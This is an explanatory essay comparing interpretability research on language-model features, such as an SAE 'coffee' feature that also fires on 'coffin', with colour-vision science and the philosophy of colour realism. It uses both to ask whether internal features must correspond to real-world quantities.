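# Should interpretability expect model features to track real-world quantities?

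## What a model feature is and what it means for one to track something

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research, try to explain what a neural network does by studying the computations inside it. They describe those computations in terms of *features*, patterns of internal activity that they take to be meaningful units. They usually name a feature after something in the world, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, coffee or sadness. These names make it natural to compare features to measuring instruments. A coffee feature's activity would then rise and fall with the amount of coffee in the text, as a thermometer's reading does with the temperature. It is unsettled whether features in general work like that, partly because people mean different things by "feature" and by the claim that a feature is "for" something.

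### One feature and its label

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) examines a feature labeled "references to coffee" in layer 29 of Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta. The feature activates on "coffee", but it also activates on "coffin" because it responds to the token "coff". A token is a chunk of text, often part of a word, that a language model handles as a unit. Given the words "He told me that, at the funeral, five people lowered the", the model normally continues with "coffin". When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model still wrote about a burial but used words like "casket" instead.

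The label came from another language model, since nobody can read through tens of thousands of features per layer. The labeling model usually receives text samples on which the feature activates and proposes a description. It then uses the description to predict the feature's activity on other samples, and the label's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. In ordinary English, "coff" is presumably part of "coffee" most of the time, so the wrong label can score well. The procedure also doesn't measure the feature's effect on the model's output.

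Accepting the label "references to coffee" means accepting more than a good score. Ronge and colleagues use a two-part test from Freiesleben, under which a part of a model represents a concept if it activates on instances of the concept and if manipulating it changes the role the concept plays in the model's predictions. A different coffee feature, from layer 18, does fairly well on both parts. It activates around coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and turning it up makes the model complete "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. But it doesn't activate on "portafilter", "ristretto" or "crema".

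Misses like these are hard to count. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026; first released by Anthropic in 2024), a study of the model Claude 3 Sonnet, reports difficulty measuring how reliably a feature activates on everything its label covers, because the study lacked an unbiased way to generate text about a concept. As a basic check, it used the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and the Golden Gate Bridge feature was the most active feature every time. This is weaker evidence about abstract features, for which the paper predicts the problem will be worse.

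### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. A layer's *activation* is the vector, or list of numbers, that it computes for a given input. Layer 18 of Llama 3.1, for example, produces a list of a few thousand numbers for the word "blue" in a given sentence. You can picture each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

A *neuron* is a single unit of the network that outputs one number. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical easy case, a neuron whose output is large whenever the current word is "blue" and near zero otherwise. Changing this neuron's output would shift the model's output towards or away from blue things. Many neurons look messier. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata) revisits the most famous example, a neuron in an image model that responded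 to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) concluded that neurons are not the natural units for people to try to understand.

A *direction* is more general than a neuron. It assigns a weight to every entry of the activation h, and the weighted sum φ·h measures how far the activation lies along the direction φ. A neuron is the special case where one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. Barez and colleagues cite a direction that researchers can add to a model's activations to make it refuse requests, or subtract to make it comply. A space with d dimensions holds only d exactly perpendicular directions but a great many nearly perpendicular ones. The *superposition hypothesis* is that models use these nearly perpendicular directions to encode more features than they have dimensions.

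### Probes, sparse autoencoders and interventions

A researcher who already has a quantity in mind can fit a *linear probe*. The probe computes w·h + b from an activation h, and the researcher chooses the weights w and the constant b to predict the quantity as well as possible. For instance, a probe could predict from a word's activation whether the word is a noun.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) needs no quantity chosen in advance. It is a second network that rewrites each activation h as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. One half of it turns h into a long list z of feature strengths, and the other half multiplies z by a matrix D, whose columns are the dictionary's directions, to rebuild the activation. Training minimizes the average, over a large body of text, of

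‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term adds up the absolute values of the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the weight of that sum. The penalty uses absolute values instead of a count of the nonzero strengths because the count's derivative is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent could not reduce it. Researchers usually also fix the length of D's columns. Otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty without using fewer features, by shrinking all the strengths and lengthening the columns to compensate. Both coffee features come from dictionaries of this kind, with about 32,000 directions per layer, eight times the number of dimensions. The formula favors rebuilding activations from few features and has no term for concepts or the world, so researchers have to check afterwards whether a feature matches coffee.

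Researchers often check this with an *intervention*, which means deliberately changing an activation to see how the model's later computation or output changes. Suppressing the "coff" feature and setting a neuron to zero are both interventions. The strength of the intervention matters. Ronge and colleagues used a coefficient of −2 to remove coffee from a completion with the layer 18 feature, and −20 for the coffin result in layer 29, where steering tends to have less influence.

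### What people call a feature

Researchers use "feature" for several kinds of object. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) lists four: a neuron, a direction, an element of an SAE's dictionary, and a node in a circuit. A circuit is a part of the network's computation that researchers identify as responsible for some behavior. A node in one might be a unit for "Paris" that feeds a later unit for "France". Some researchers still treat neurons as features, despite the newer uses of the term. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAEs provide, and Cammarata argues that a network's own neurons are its legible building blocks. Anthropic's researchers, writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, also allow for features that span several dimensions of activation space rather than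 a single line.

Other definitions require a feature to play a role in the model. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* defines a feature as a linear direction with a specific function in the model. Barez and colleagues define it as a geometric structure in activation space whose activity both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. By that standard, the layer 29 unit is a decent feature for "coff" and a poor one for coffee. Barez and colleagues add that a concept need not have a human name, as long as it is a distinct unit of information that recurs across contexts.

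The forum post *In the context of AI interp. What is a feature exactly?* attributes another definition to Chris Olah's team at Anthropic, in which a feature is something that a large enough network would dedicate a neuron to. The post objects that this doesn't explain why a network's units should line up with human categories. It also raises the question of whether a quantity such as length gets a direction if gender does.

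A feature is a neuron, direction, region or curved surface in activation space that someone proposes, possibly wrongly, as a meaningful unit of the model. This is a safer starting point than a definition that assumes the proposal is correct.

### Vehicle and content

Even a researcher who takes features to be directions can use "the coffee feature" to mean either the direction or coffee itself. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a philosopher's post on interpretability, quotes well-known papers that switch between the two meanings. In a 2020 paper by Olah and colleagues, features are sometimes parts of the network, connected by weights, and sometimes things in the picture, like a dog's head.

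Philosophers of mind distinguish a representation's *vehicle*, the internal state that does the representing, from its *content*, which is what that state is about. On a map, a blue line is the vehicle and the river is the content. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) reserves "feature" for the pattern in the input and calls the direction that encodes it a "feature vector". Mechanistic interpretability researchers more often call the vehicle the feature, so asking what a feature represents means asking about its content.

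Finding an internal state that represents something does not settle what it represents. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, ask what makes a state represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. The answer might lie in the inputs that activate the state, the outputs it leads to, the training examples, or its relations to other internal states.

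A neuron's inputs and its effect on the output can suggest different meanings. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a Llama model that promotes the token "John" both when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. These subjects are unrelated, but the neuron has the same effect on the output in both cases. Its automatic label, which describes only when the neuron activates, does not mention John. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) adds that whether a neuron has one meaning or several can depend on what one counts as a single concept.

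### Tracking, correlation and use

A feature *tracks* a quantity if it varies with that quantity when conditions change, not only in the data where the link was found. Suppose a model reads weather reports from Boston, and one of its features rises and falls with the temperature. The feature might track temperature, or it might just follow the month, since Boston is mostly warm in July and cold in January. Reports from Sydney, where January is hot, would distinguish these possibilities immediately, while more reports from Boston would do so slowly, through the occasional warm winter day.

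The coffee label failed in the same way. In text without coffins, "mentions coffee" and "contains coff" make nearly the same predictions. This is a reason to ask what a high score was measured against. Tigges and colleagues report that written descriptions of neurons let a judge model predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron will activate in a passage, when the comparison is random text. But random text contains few coffins, so "references to coffee" would probably pass such a test too. (They ran harder tests as well, such as using the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.)

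Whether the model *uses* a feature is a separate question, which depends on whether its later computation relies on that feature. Joshi and colleagues discuss BERT, an early Google language model. A linear probe can read parts of speech from BERT's activations with more than 97% accuracy, but when Elazar and colleagues removed the information that such probes rely on, BERT predicted words almost as well as before. Some of the probe's accuracy may not come from BERT, since Hewitt and Liang found that similar probes can score highly on random labels, apparently by memorizing them.

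A model can also use a feature that does not track what its label names. For example, the "coff" feature clearly affects the output but does not track coffee.

Joshi and colleagues apply the same caution to refusal. If a layer's activations predict whether a model will refuse a request, refusal is decodable from that layer. But the layer may not compute refusal, because an earlier layer could encode something else that affects both the activations and the refusal. If changing the activations also changes the refusals, researchers have evidence that the model uses the information in that layer, at least under the conditions they tested. Williams and colleagues include use in their definition of a representation, which is an internal component whose function is to encode information about external things and so drive appropriate behavior. This definition excludes information that a probe can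 extract but the model ignores.

### Three readings

People who agree on all of these terms can still disagree about what features are.

On the detector reading, a feature's role is to track some property of the world, such as the temperature or whether a text is about coffee. A correct label names that property, and a feature that tracks no such property is either an error or something researchers do not yet understand.

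On the construction reading, a feature is a dimension that the model constructs from its inputs because it is useful for the model's task. The feature does not correspond to any single external variable, but it can still be stable, measurable and causally important inside the model.

A proposed feature may also be neither, and come instead from the method that found it or from the researcher's labeling. In that case, the model does not compute with it as a unit.

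Constructions and useful fictions are easy to confuse because both are useful to somebody. A construction is useful in the model's own computation, whereas a useful fiction helps only the researcher. Joshi and colleagues ask whether a "deception feature" is something a model really represents or a useful fiction that helps researchers predict and steer its behavior. The right reading could also differ between features in the same model.

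The choice matters most when researchers can't find a matching quantity. Suppose a direction turns up reliably and changes the output consistently, but corresponds to no quantity anyone can identify in the world. On the detector reading, this is evidence against the feature, and the researcher should either keep looking for the quantity or give the feature up. On the construction reading, it matters very little, and the researcher should instead ask what the model does with the direction and whether the direction behaves the same way under new conditions. If the feature is neither a detector nor a construction, the missing match is unsurprising, but finding one would not have validated the feature, since a direction can correlate with a real quantity that the model never uses. Human hue similarly corresponds to no single physical variable, yet people can still measure it and rely on it.

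## How color vision builds dimensions that match no single physical variable

Hue is the aspect of color that distinguishes red from yellow or blue. The visual system derives it from a spectrum, the amount of light at each wavelength from roughly 380 to 780 nanometers, and the result is a position on a circle. Vision scientists can write the early steps of this process as equations but understand the later steps much less well.

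### From a spectrum to three numbers

Most of the light people see has bounced off a surface. If the illumination delivers E(λ) at wavelength λ and the surface reflects a fraction R(λ) of it, the light that reaches the eye is E(λ)R(λ). Cones, the eye's receptors for color, absorb this light. Most people have three types: L cones are most sensitive to long wavelengths, M cones to middle ones and S cones to short ones. A cone of type i, with sensitivity sᵢ(λ), gives the response

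cᵢ = ∫ E(λ) R(λ) sᵢ(λ) dλ

A cone adds up light from all wavelengths, weighting each by the cone's sensitivity to it. The wavelengths that contributed can't be recovered from the total, so a weak light near the cone's peak sensitivity can produce the same response as a strong light far from it.

The textbook chapter *Color Vision* expresses the same step as a matrix multiplication. A spectrum sampled at every nanometer is a list of 401 numbers, and the cones reduce it to three.

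Each of the three weighted totals is a physical quantity in a weak sense, since anyone with the right filter could measure it. But the weights come from the pigment in the cone, so someone who studied only light would have no reason to single out that total.

A cone's response is also a poor guide to the surface. *Reconciling Color Vision Models With Midget Ganglion Cell Receptive Fields* points out that a red, yellow, violet or white surface can activate L cones. The illumination also varies, because the mix of blue skylight and direct sunlight changes over the day. According to the same review, hue perception serves to provide information about surfaces, such as whether fruit is ripe or a child is getting sunburned. If that is right, the visual system has to infer something about the surface's reflectance, R(λ), from cone responses that sum the product of R(λ) and the illumination, E(λ),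 across wavelengths.

### Different lights that look the same

A small example shows how much the cones discard. Suppose the spectrum had only four bands and the cones had these sensitivities:

- S = (1, 0, 0, 0)
- M = (0, 2, 1, 0)
- L = (0, 1, 2, 1)

An even light, (4, 4, 4, 4), gives S = 4, M = 8 + 4 = 12 and L = 4 + 8 + 4 = 16. The light (4, 5, 2, 7) gives S = 4, M = 10 + 2 = 12 and L = 5 + 4 + 7 = 16. The two lights differ in three of their four bands but produce identical cone responses, so later stages of the visual system cannot distinguish them. Vision scientists call such lights *metamers*, and color-matching experiments depend on them.

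The difference between the two lights is (0, 1, −2, 3), which doesn't change any of the three cone totals. You can add any multiple of it to the even light without changing the color, as long as no band drops below zero. For example, adding it twice gives (4, 6, 0, 10). With four bands and three cone types, there is one independent way to change the light without changing its color, and with a spectrum of 401 numbers there are 398.

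Two surfaces with different reflectances can also be metamers under one lamp and stop matching under another. Suppose one surface reflects 40% of the light in every band and another reflects 40%, 50%, 20% and 70%. Under a lamp that gives 10 units in each band, they send the eye exactly the two lights above, so they match. If the lamp's output in the fourth band doubles, the L responses become 20 and 23, and the surfaces no longer match.

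### Why vision subtracts one cone from another

The sensitivities of L and M cones overlap heavily, so their responses tend to rise and fall together. If the eye sent both to the brain unchanged, one signal would mostly repeat the other.

Suppose the L and M signals each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.95. Take their sum and their difference, and divide both by √2 to keep the scale the same:

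Var[(L + M)/√2] = (1 + 1 + 2 × 0.95)/2 = 1.95

Var[(L − M)/√2] = (1 + 1 − 2 × 0.95)/2 = 0.05

The sum and the difference are uncorrelated, because their covariance is (Var L − Var M)/2, which is zero. The sum is close to brightness. The difference has only 2.5% of the total variance, but it isolates what distinguishes L from M, and a separate channel can amplify it. An axis that subtracts one cone signal from another, like L − M, is called an *opponent axis*. It is still a weighted total over the light's spectrum, but some wavelengths now have negative weights, and no physical component of the light corresponds to it.

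Buchsbaum and Gottschalk (1983) applied this reasoning to all three cone types and derived one brightness channel and two opponent channels. These channels resembled the responses of neurons in the retina and in the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the eye to the visual cortex. Their work followed Barlow's 1961 proposal that early sensory processing removes redundancy.

The resemblance is weaker evidence than it looks, because the method had to produce opponent axes. Buchsbaum and Gottschalk required the axes to be perpendicular, as principal component analysis (PCA) does. If all three cone signals correlate positively, the axis with the most variance gives them all positive weights, so any axis perpendicular to it must mix positive and negative weights.

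Removing correlations doesn't determine a unique pair of axes either. In the two-cone example, 3.67L − 2.66M and 3.67M − 2.66L are also uncorrelated, to within rounding, so justifying one particular pair takes some further requirement.

In *Color opponency is an efficient representation of spectral properties in natural scenes*, Lee, Wachtler and Sejnowski (2002) used independent component analysis, which finds signals that are as statistically independent as possible and, unlike PCA, doesn't require perpendicular axes. They applied it to small patches from eight outdoor images taken around Bristol, England, with the light at each pixel measured in 31 wavelength bands. The method still produced mostly opponent color axes. It encoded a patch in 1.83 bits on average, compared with 4.46 for PCA at the same precision.

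They then replaced the human cones with three imaginary sensors whose sensitivities did not overlap at all. If overlap were the only reason for opponency, it should have disappeared, but the axes were still strongly opponent. The correlations between the long-wavelength and middle-wavelength signals help to explain this:

| | Natural spectra | Random spectra |
|---|---|---|
| Human L and M cones | 0.99 | 0.91 |
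| Non-overlapping sensors | 0.94 | 0 |

Natural spectra are fairly smooth, so a surface that reflects a lot of light at one wavelength usually reflects a lot at nearby ones. This smoothness is enough to make the sensors' signals redundant. Opponent axes also appeared with narrower sensors placed further apart, so finding them doesn't depend much on the sensors. But Lee and colleagues used only eight images, all from one part of England, and they think the exact tilt of their axes probably reflects the colors in those images.

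The opponent axes thus owe something to the world, because they suit the statistics of natural light. But a system can adapt its axes to its surroundings without any of those axes measuring a property of those surroundings. *Misconceptions about colour categories* makes a related point when it describes opponency as a result of perceptual processing and not a physical property of the light that reaches the eye. (Whether color itself is a property of objects is a separate question, on which philosophers disagree.)

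### How a line of wavelengths becomes a circle of hues

Wavelengths lie on a line, with violet and red at opposite ends of the visible range. Yet violet looks more like red than green does, and the hues between violet and red complete a circle.

The four-band example is enough to produce this. First, rescale the cone signals so that an even light gives the same value in all three, by dividing M by 3 and L by 4. Then compute two opponent coordinates:

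x = L − M

y = S − (L + M)/2

Any even light, dim or bright, is at zero on both axes and counts as gray. Every other light lies in some direction from gray. Making it brighter moves it farther from gray but doesn't change the direction, so the angle can represent its hue.

| Light | x | y | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band 1 only (shortest wavelengths) | 0 | 1 | 90° |
| Band 2 only | −0.42 | −0.46 | 228° |
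| Band 3 only | 0.17 | −0.42 | 292° |
| Band 4 only (longest wavelengths) | 0.25 | −0.13 | 333° |
| 1 unit of band 1 plus 4 units of band 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 27° |

As the wavelength increases, the angle goes from 90° to 333°. No single band lands in the remaining 117°, but mixtures of the two end bands fill it, and these are the example's purples. In a real eye, too, a purple needs strong S and L responses with a relatively weak M response. No single wavelength provides that, because the wavelengths between the two ends of the spectrum excite M cones.

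The hue circle depends on how many cone types the eye has. Removing overall intensity from three cone signals leaves two dimensions, and the directions in a plane form a circle. People with only two working cone types have a single opponent axis, so colors can differ from gray in only two directions, and the same wavelengths produce no circle for them. With four cone types, the directions would form a sphere.

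The arithmetic explains why hues form a closed circle, but not how people perceive the spacing between them. Hues that look equally far apart are not evenly spaced in cone coordinates, and adding white light to a single wavelength can shift its apparent hue. *Spaces in the Brain* contrasts a cube of receptor signals with a perceived color space shaped like a double cone, and finds that neither directly represents the light spectrum. It also claims that the subjective color circle corresponds to nothing in sensory physiology. This claim is fair for the details of the perceived circle, but too strong if it means that cone signals can't yield a closed set of hues, since subtracting them is enough to produce one.

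### The perceived axes are not the cone-opponent axes

In the nineteenth century, the physiologist Ewald Hering proposed opponent colors on different grounds. He noticed that nothing looks both reddish and greenish, or both yellowish and bluish, and concluded that all hues vary along a red–green axis and a yellow–blue axis. The ends of these axes are the four *unique hues*. Unique yellow, for example, has no trace of red or green, whereas orange seems to contain both red and yellow.

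Some neurons subtract cone signals, comparing either L with M or S with L + M. Their axes do not match Hering's, although many textbooks equated the two. The colors that best drive the S-versus-(L + M) neurons are a lavender and a lime green, not blue and yellow. Unique red lies near one end of the L − M axis, but the other three unique hues do not lie at the ends of either axis.

Researchers can still describe Hering's axes using cone signals if they choose different weights. *Colour Constancy Across the Life Span* does this for the red–green axis. A yellow that looks neither reddish nor greenish should produce zero in a red–green mechanism, so its cone signals satisfy

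w_L L + w_M M + w_S S = 0

The lights that satisfy this equation form a plane in the three-dimensional space of cone signals, and the weights give the direction perpendicular to the plane. Researchers estimate the weights from people's choices of unique yellow. *Colour appearance and compensation in the near periphery* likewise designed its model's blue–yellow channel to output zero at a unique green of 512 nanometers, and noted that the perceptual axes differ from the cone-opponent ones.

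In a linear model like this, Hering's axes and the cone-opponent axes are two bases for the same space. Each set can be computed from the other, so choosing between them takes evidence beyond the three cone numbers, such as neurons' responses or people's judgments. Here, those two kinds of evidence favor different axes.

*From pictures to reality* still defends Hering's account, crediting it with explaining color experience without any assumptions about wavelength. It says the hue-cancellation experiments of the 1950s and the discovery of opponent neurons validated the account. The neurons support Hering's general idea of subtraction, but they subtract along different axes from the ones he proposed. The cancellation experiments are less decisive than they once seemed, because *Artificial psychophysics questions classical hue cancellation experiments* found that different internal architectures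 can give similar results.

Nobody yet has a full account of the steps after the cone-opponent neurons. Witzel and Gegenfurtner (2018) consider a photograph of a banana that records the full spectrum at each pixel. For every pixel, they can compute the cone responses, the opponent signals, and roughly how that point of light would look under controlled laboratory conditions, but they cannot predict from these values what color the banana will appear to be.

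### Are the unique hues special?

If red, green, yellow and blue are the basic components of hue, then people's judgments of mixed hues should depend on their judgments of the basic ones. For instance, someone whose unique blue and unique green both lie at longer wavelengths than most people's should also choose a longer-wavelength blue-green. Malkoc, Kay and Webster (2005) tested this by comparing how people differ in their choices of unique hues and of mixtures such as blue-green. The unique hues varied about as much from person to person as the mixtures did, and a person's unique hues poorly predicted their choices of mixtures. This is hard to reconcile with the standard model, in which two channels generate every hue.

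The wavelength that people pick as unique green varies by up to 70 nanometers from person to person, although each individual's choices are consistent to within a few nanometers. Known differences in people's cones do not explain such a large spread. Experience may contribute, since Neitz and colleagues (2002) found that unique yellow shifted towards longer wavelengths after people spent several days in reddish surroundings.

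There is also evidence on the other side. *A neural signature of the unique hues* (Forder, Bosten and colleagues, 2017) recorded electrical activity from people's scalps and found that some components of the response came earlier for unique hues than for intermediate ones. The colors had equal luminance and saturation, as measured in a standard color space, so that no hue would stand out just for being more vivid.

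Saturation has distorted much of the other evidence. Many studies of color naming use the most saturated chips available in the Munsell system, a standard catalog of painted samples. Its reds, yellows, greens and blues reach especially high saturation, partly because of the available pigments. Witzel, Maule and Franklin (2019), in *Red, yellow, green, and blue are not particularly colorful*, tested whether these hues are also more colorful to the eye. For each hue, they estimated how many just-noticeable steps separate gray from the most saturated color a person could see. The unique hues did not have unusually many steps, and many intermediate hues had more.

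The choice of samples can also change which hues people pick as unique. In *Variation of Saturation Across Hue Affects Unique and Typical Hue Choices*, 23 people picked unique hues from two sets of colors whose saturation peaked at different hues. Their choices of all four unique hues shifted towards the more saturated hues. Forder, Bosten and colleagues largely avoid this problem, although which colors count as equally saturated depends on the color space. Their result is therefore among the better evidence that unique hues are special in the brain, but it doesn't connect those hues to anything in the world.

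### A proposed physical correlate

Philipona and O'Regan (2006), in *Color naming, unique hues, and hue cancellation predicted from singularities in reflection properties*, proposed such a connection. They looked at how a surface changes light instead of at how neurons process it. Let u be the three cone responses to the illumination itself and v the three responses to the light after it reflects off a surface. Across many kinds of daylight, a single 3 × 3 matrix A for each surface relates the two almost perfectly:

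v = A u

The eigenvalues of A are the factors by which the surface scales light along three directions in cone space. For most surfaces, all three are substantial. Philipona and O'Regan call a surface *singular* when one or two are close to zero, which keeps the reflected signals near a plane or a line however the daylight changes. A deep red surface, for example, reflects little except long wavelengths, so a change in the illumination mostly makes the three cone responses rise or fall together.

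They computed a singularity score for 320 Munsell chips and compared the scores with the World Color Survey, in which speakers of 110 languages picked the best example of each of their color terms. The most singular chips were close to the most popular choices for red, yellow, green and blue. If that result holds up, these four apparently subjective choices correspond to a regularity in how surfaces reflect light. The regularity would also be useful, because a surface whose reflected light changes in fewer ways is easier to recognize as the illumination changes.

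In *Reply to Philipona and O'Regan*, Johnson and Wright object, among other things, to the choice of axes. Any list of three numbers can become a list with just one nonzero entry if you choose the axes to suit it, and Philipona and O'Regan used different axes for every surface. Johnson and Wright compare this to a baker who boasts of a cake with a single ingredient, when that ingredient is a mixture of flour, butter, sugar, egg, milk and baking powder.

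This is a good warning about coordinates, but the finding still holds because the eigenvalues of A are the same in any basis. A surface that squeezes light into a plane does so whatever axes one uses. Later calculations confirmed that replacing L, M and S with the decorrelated signals L − M, L + M and S doesn't change the singularities. The objection still applies to the special directions, which differ between surfaces and may have no useful interpretation.

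Johnson and Wright also criticized the score, which is the larger of two ratios between successive eigenvalues, because multiplying all three eigenvalues by a constant leaves it unchanged. That seems to be a strength, since a darker version of the same surface reflects less light but doesn't restrict the light to fewer dimensions.

Their objections about language are harder to answer. Only 38 of the 110 languages had basic terms for all four colors, and many used one term for both green and blue. Speakers also agreed only modestly on the best examples of these colors. Of roughly 2,640 speakers, 752 chose the most popular yellow chip and only 253 chose the most popular blue one, while 2,048 chose the same white chip. Philipona and O'Regan had also compared the two patterns by eye, without a statistical test. They rejected the criticisms in a 2008 reply.

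Witzel, Cinotti and O'Regan (2015), in *What determines the relationship between color naming, unique hues, and sensory singularities*, supplied the missing statistics, finding that singularity scores correlated with the survey choices at r = 0.64, which accounts for 41% of the variance. The relationship held under fluorescent lights and randomly generated ones. It also held for sensors very unlike human cones, including some with no overlap and some that responded equally across a whole block of wavelengths. It broke down when the researchers confined the sensors to a small part of the visible range. These results are what one would expect if singularity were mainly a property of the surfaces and not of the human eye.

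But the singularity scores correlated even more strongly with the chips' saturation (r = 0.70) than with people's choices. When Witzel, Cinotti and O'Regan replaced the most saturated chips with duller ones of the same hue and lightness, the scores accounted for only 2% of the variance in the choices, and their peaks no longer fell on the unique hues.

This is a slightly unfair test of whether singularity explains the survey, because the speakers chose among the saturated chips and never saw the duller set. A separate analysis that controlled for saturation statistically still left a correlation of 0.54, so singularity may help explain why people favored particular chips. It explains unique hue much less well. A unique blue can be pale or vivid, dark or light, as long as it looks neither reddish nor greenish. A property that distinguishes vivid blue surfaces but disappears in duller ones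 of the same hue can't be what all unique blues have in common.

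## What philosophers say colors are

Vision scientists have not found a physical variable that matches hue, and many of them conclude that tomatoes are not really red. The neuroscientist Semir Zeki wrote in 1983 that the nervous system constructs "a property of the brain, not the world outside". Philosophers disagree about whether this conclusion follows. Their positions cover most of the options open to a researcher who finds a stable feature in a model but can't find a real-world quantity that it tracks.

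### Two questions about a tomato

Byrne and Hilbert (2003), in *Color realism and color science*, divide the problem of color realism into two questions. In good light, ripe tomatoes, strawberries and cherries all appear to have a property that English speakers call "red". The first question is whether they really have that property, and the second is what the property is.

Someone can coherently deny that tomatoes are red. A thing can look a certain way without being that way, as when two lines of equal length look unequal in the Müller-Lyer illusion. People who deny that tomatoes are red think this happens whenever an object looks colored.

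Byrne and Hilbert suspect that many scientists deny that physical objects are colored because they confuse the vehicle of a representation with its content. Seeing a tomato is presumably an event in the brain (the vehicle) that represents red (the content) without being red itself. Someone who misses this distinction can easily conclude that color is in the brain because color experience is.

Another mistake is to confuse a property with the conditions for detecting it. A thermostat can detect that a room is below 65°F only if someone has set its dial correctly, but the room can be below 65°F however the dial is set. Likewise, people need cones and a brain to see red, but it doesn't follow that red depends on cones or brains.

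### Colors as types of reflectance

Byrne and Hilbert answer "yes" to the first question. They are *physicalists* about color, meaning they take colors to be physical properties, and they identify the property by elimination. It should belong to the tomato, because the tomato is what looks red. It should also stay the same when the tomato moves from a sunny garden to a lamplit kitchen, since tomatoes don't seem to change color when moved. This rules out properties of the light that reaches the eye. Finally, a visual system with three types of cone must be able to recover it, at least roughly. The surface's reflectance meets these conditions.

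Byrne and Hilbert identify each color with a type, or set, of reflectances. A color can't be one particular reflectance, because metamers look the same but have different reflectances. Even without metamers, Byrne and Hilbert would need sets, since two purple objects usually have different reflectances.

The resulting sets are a strange mixture. Many things that look blue reflect relatively more short-wavelength light, but ripe blueberries often reflect more of the long wavelengths (Rosenqvist 2023, in *Philosophy of Color*). Byrne and Hilbert admit that their sets are "quite uninteresting from the point of view of physics". They still think that whether an object belongs to a set is a fact about the object, and that rubies would have had their reflectance type even if humans had never evolved.

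You could sort pebbles by whether they fit through the neck of a certain bottle. Only the bottle makes that class of pebbles interesting, but each pebble would keep its size if the bottle broke. In a commentary on the article, Huettel, Polger and Riley make a less favorable comparison, to the set of all things between two and three feet away from them. Each thing in the set exists independently of them, but the set's membership changes whenever they move.

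The right comparison depends on what "red" names. It could name a fixed set of reflectances, which human eyes helped to pick out but which would stay the same if our eyes changed. Byrne and Hilbert need this reading, because if "red" instead names whatever reflectances human eyes group together, the set changes with the eyes and color is a relation to perceivers.

### Lights, filters and fireflies

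Reflectance doesn't explain why a traffic light looks red, because the lamp emits most of the light that reaches the eye. Byrne and Hilbert still hold that lamps and tomatoes have the same kind of color. Lamps, glasses of beer and tomatoes can match in color, which suggests that vision represents them all as having the same property.

They instead extend reflectance to *productance*, a surface's disposition to send out light, by reflecting, emitting or transmitting it, in some proportion to the light that falls on it. Suppose that at one wavelength the incoming light has intensity i, and the surface reflects a fraction r of it and emits light of intensity e. Its productance at that wavelength is

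(ri + e)/i = r + e/i

For a tomato, e is zero and productance equals reflectance. For a lamp with r = 0.2 and e = 30, productance is 0.5 if i = 100 and 3.2 if i = 10. A lamp's productance is therefore relative to a chosen illumination, and it can be greater than 1. Byrne and Hilbert imagine lighting a colored filter evenly from both sides, so that the light passing through it counts too.

Jakab and McLaughlin, who are also physicalists, object that the formula divides by zero for a firefly in total darkness. Byrne and Hilbert's *Color realism redux* (2003), a reply to the commentators, answers that the i in the formula is a reference illumination, not the light actually present. The firefly has a productance relative to daylight even at midnight, just as a tomato in a closed refrigerator has a reflectance. This seems right, although it makes the color of a lamp a more complicated property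 than it appears to be.

### Hue magnitudes

A harder problem for physicalists is explaining the relations between colors. The philosopher C. L. Hardin argued in a 1993 book that some reds are neither yellowish nor bluish, whereas every orange is both reddish and yellowish. If colors were types of reflectance, these types should also divide into pure and mixed ones, but nothing in the reflectance curves of red, yellow and orange objects suggests such a division. The curves also don't show that purple is more similar to blue than to green.

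Byrne and Hilbert respond by changing their account of what color experience represents. They propose that vision represents an object as having certain proportions of four *hue magnitudes*, R, Y, G and B. They compare this to describing a rectangle by its height as a percentage of its height plus its width. If one rectangle's figure is 25% and another's is 20%, we can work out which is skinnier. Similarly, an orange object might look 60% R and 40% Y, and a purple one 55% R and 45% B. Purple resembles blue because both involve B. Green can be pure because an object can look 100% G, but nothing can look orange without some R and some Y.

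This explains the relations between hues only if the magnitudes are physical. Byrne and Hilbert sketch how they could be. Imagine lighting the object with equal energy at every wavelength, and let L, M and S be the degrees to which the reflected light would stimulate the three types of cone. The object has some R if L is greater than M, and more R the greater the difference. The other three magnitudes work similarly:

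- R: L is greater than M
- G: M is greater than L
- Y: L + M is greater than S
- B: S is greater than L + M

In the simplest version, the values are the differences. A surface with L = 6, M = 5 and S = 10 then has R = 6 − 5 = 1 and Y = 11 − 10 = 1, so it is an orange that is equally red and yellow. Raising S to 11 reduces Y to 0 and leaves a pure red. Raising S to 12 gives R = 1 and B = 1, which is purple.

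Several commentators pointed out that opponent axes like these don't line up with the hues that people pick as unique, so the formulas put pure yellow, green and blue in the wrong places. Byrne and Hilbert replied that they had only meant to illustrate the idea with a very simple model, and that the magnitudes are types of reflectance and don't depend on cones. This reply protects the view from the mismatch but leaves the magnitudes undefined.

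### No ruler for hue

In a commentary on the article, Hardin questions whether the cone formulas describe anything independent of people. People differ in how their visual systems balance the opponent signals, and one person's balance shifts with the brightness, size and duration of what they are looking at. Researchers can measure how accurately someone judges length by checking the judgments against a ruler. Hardin argues that because there is no similar instrument for hue, it is nonsense to ask how accurately someone judges it, and we can only ask how much people agree.

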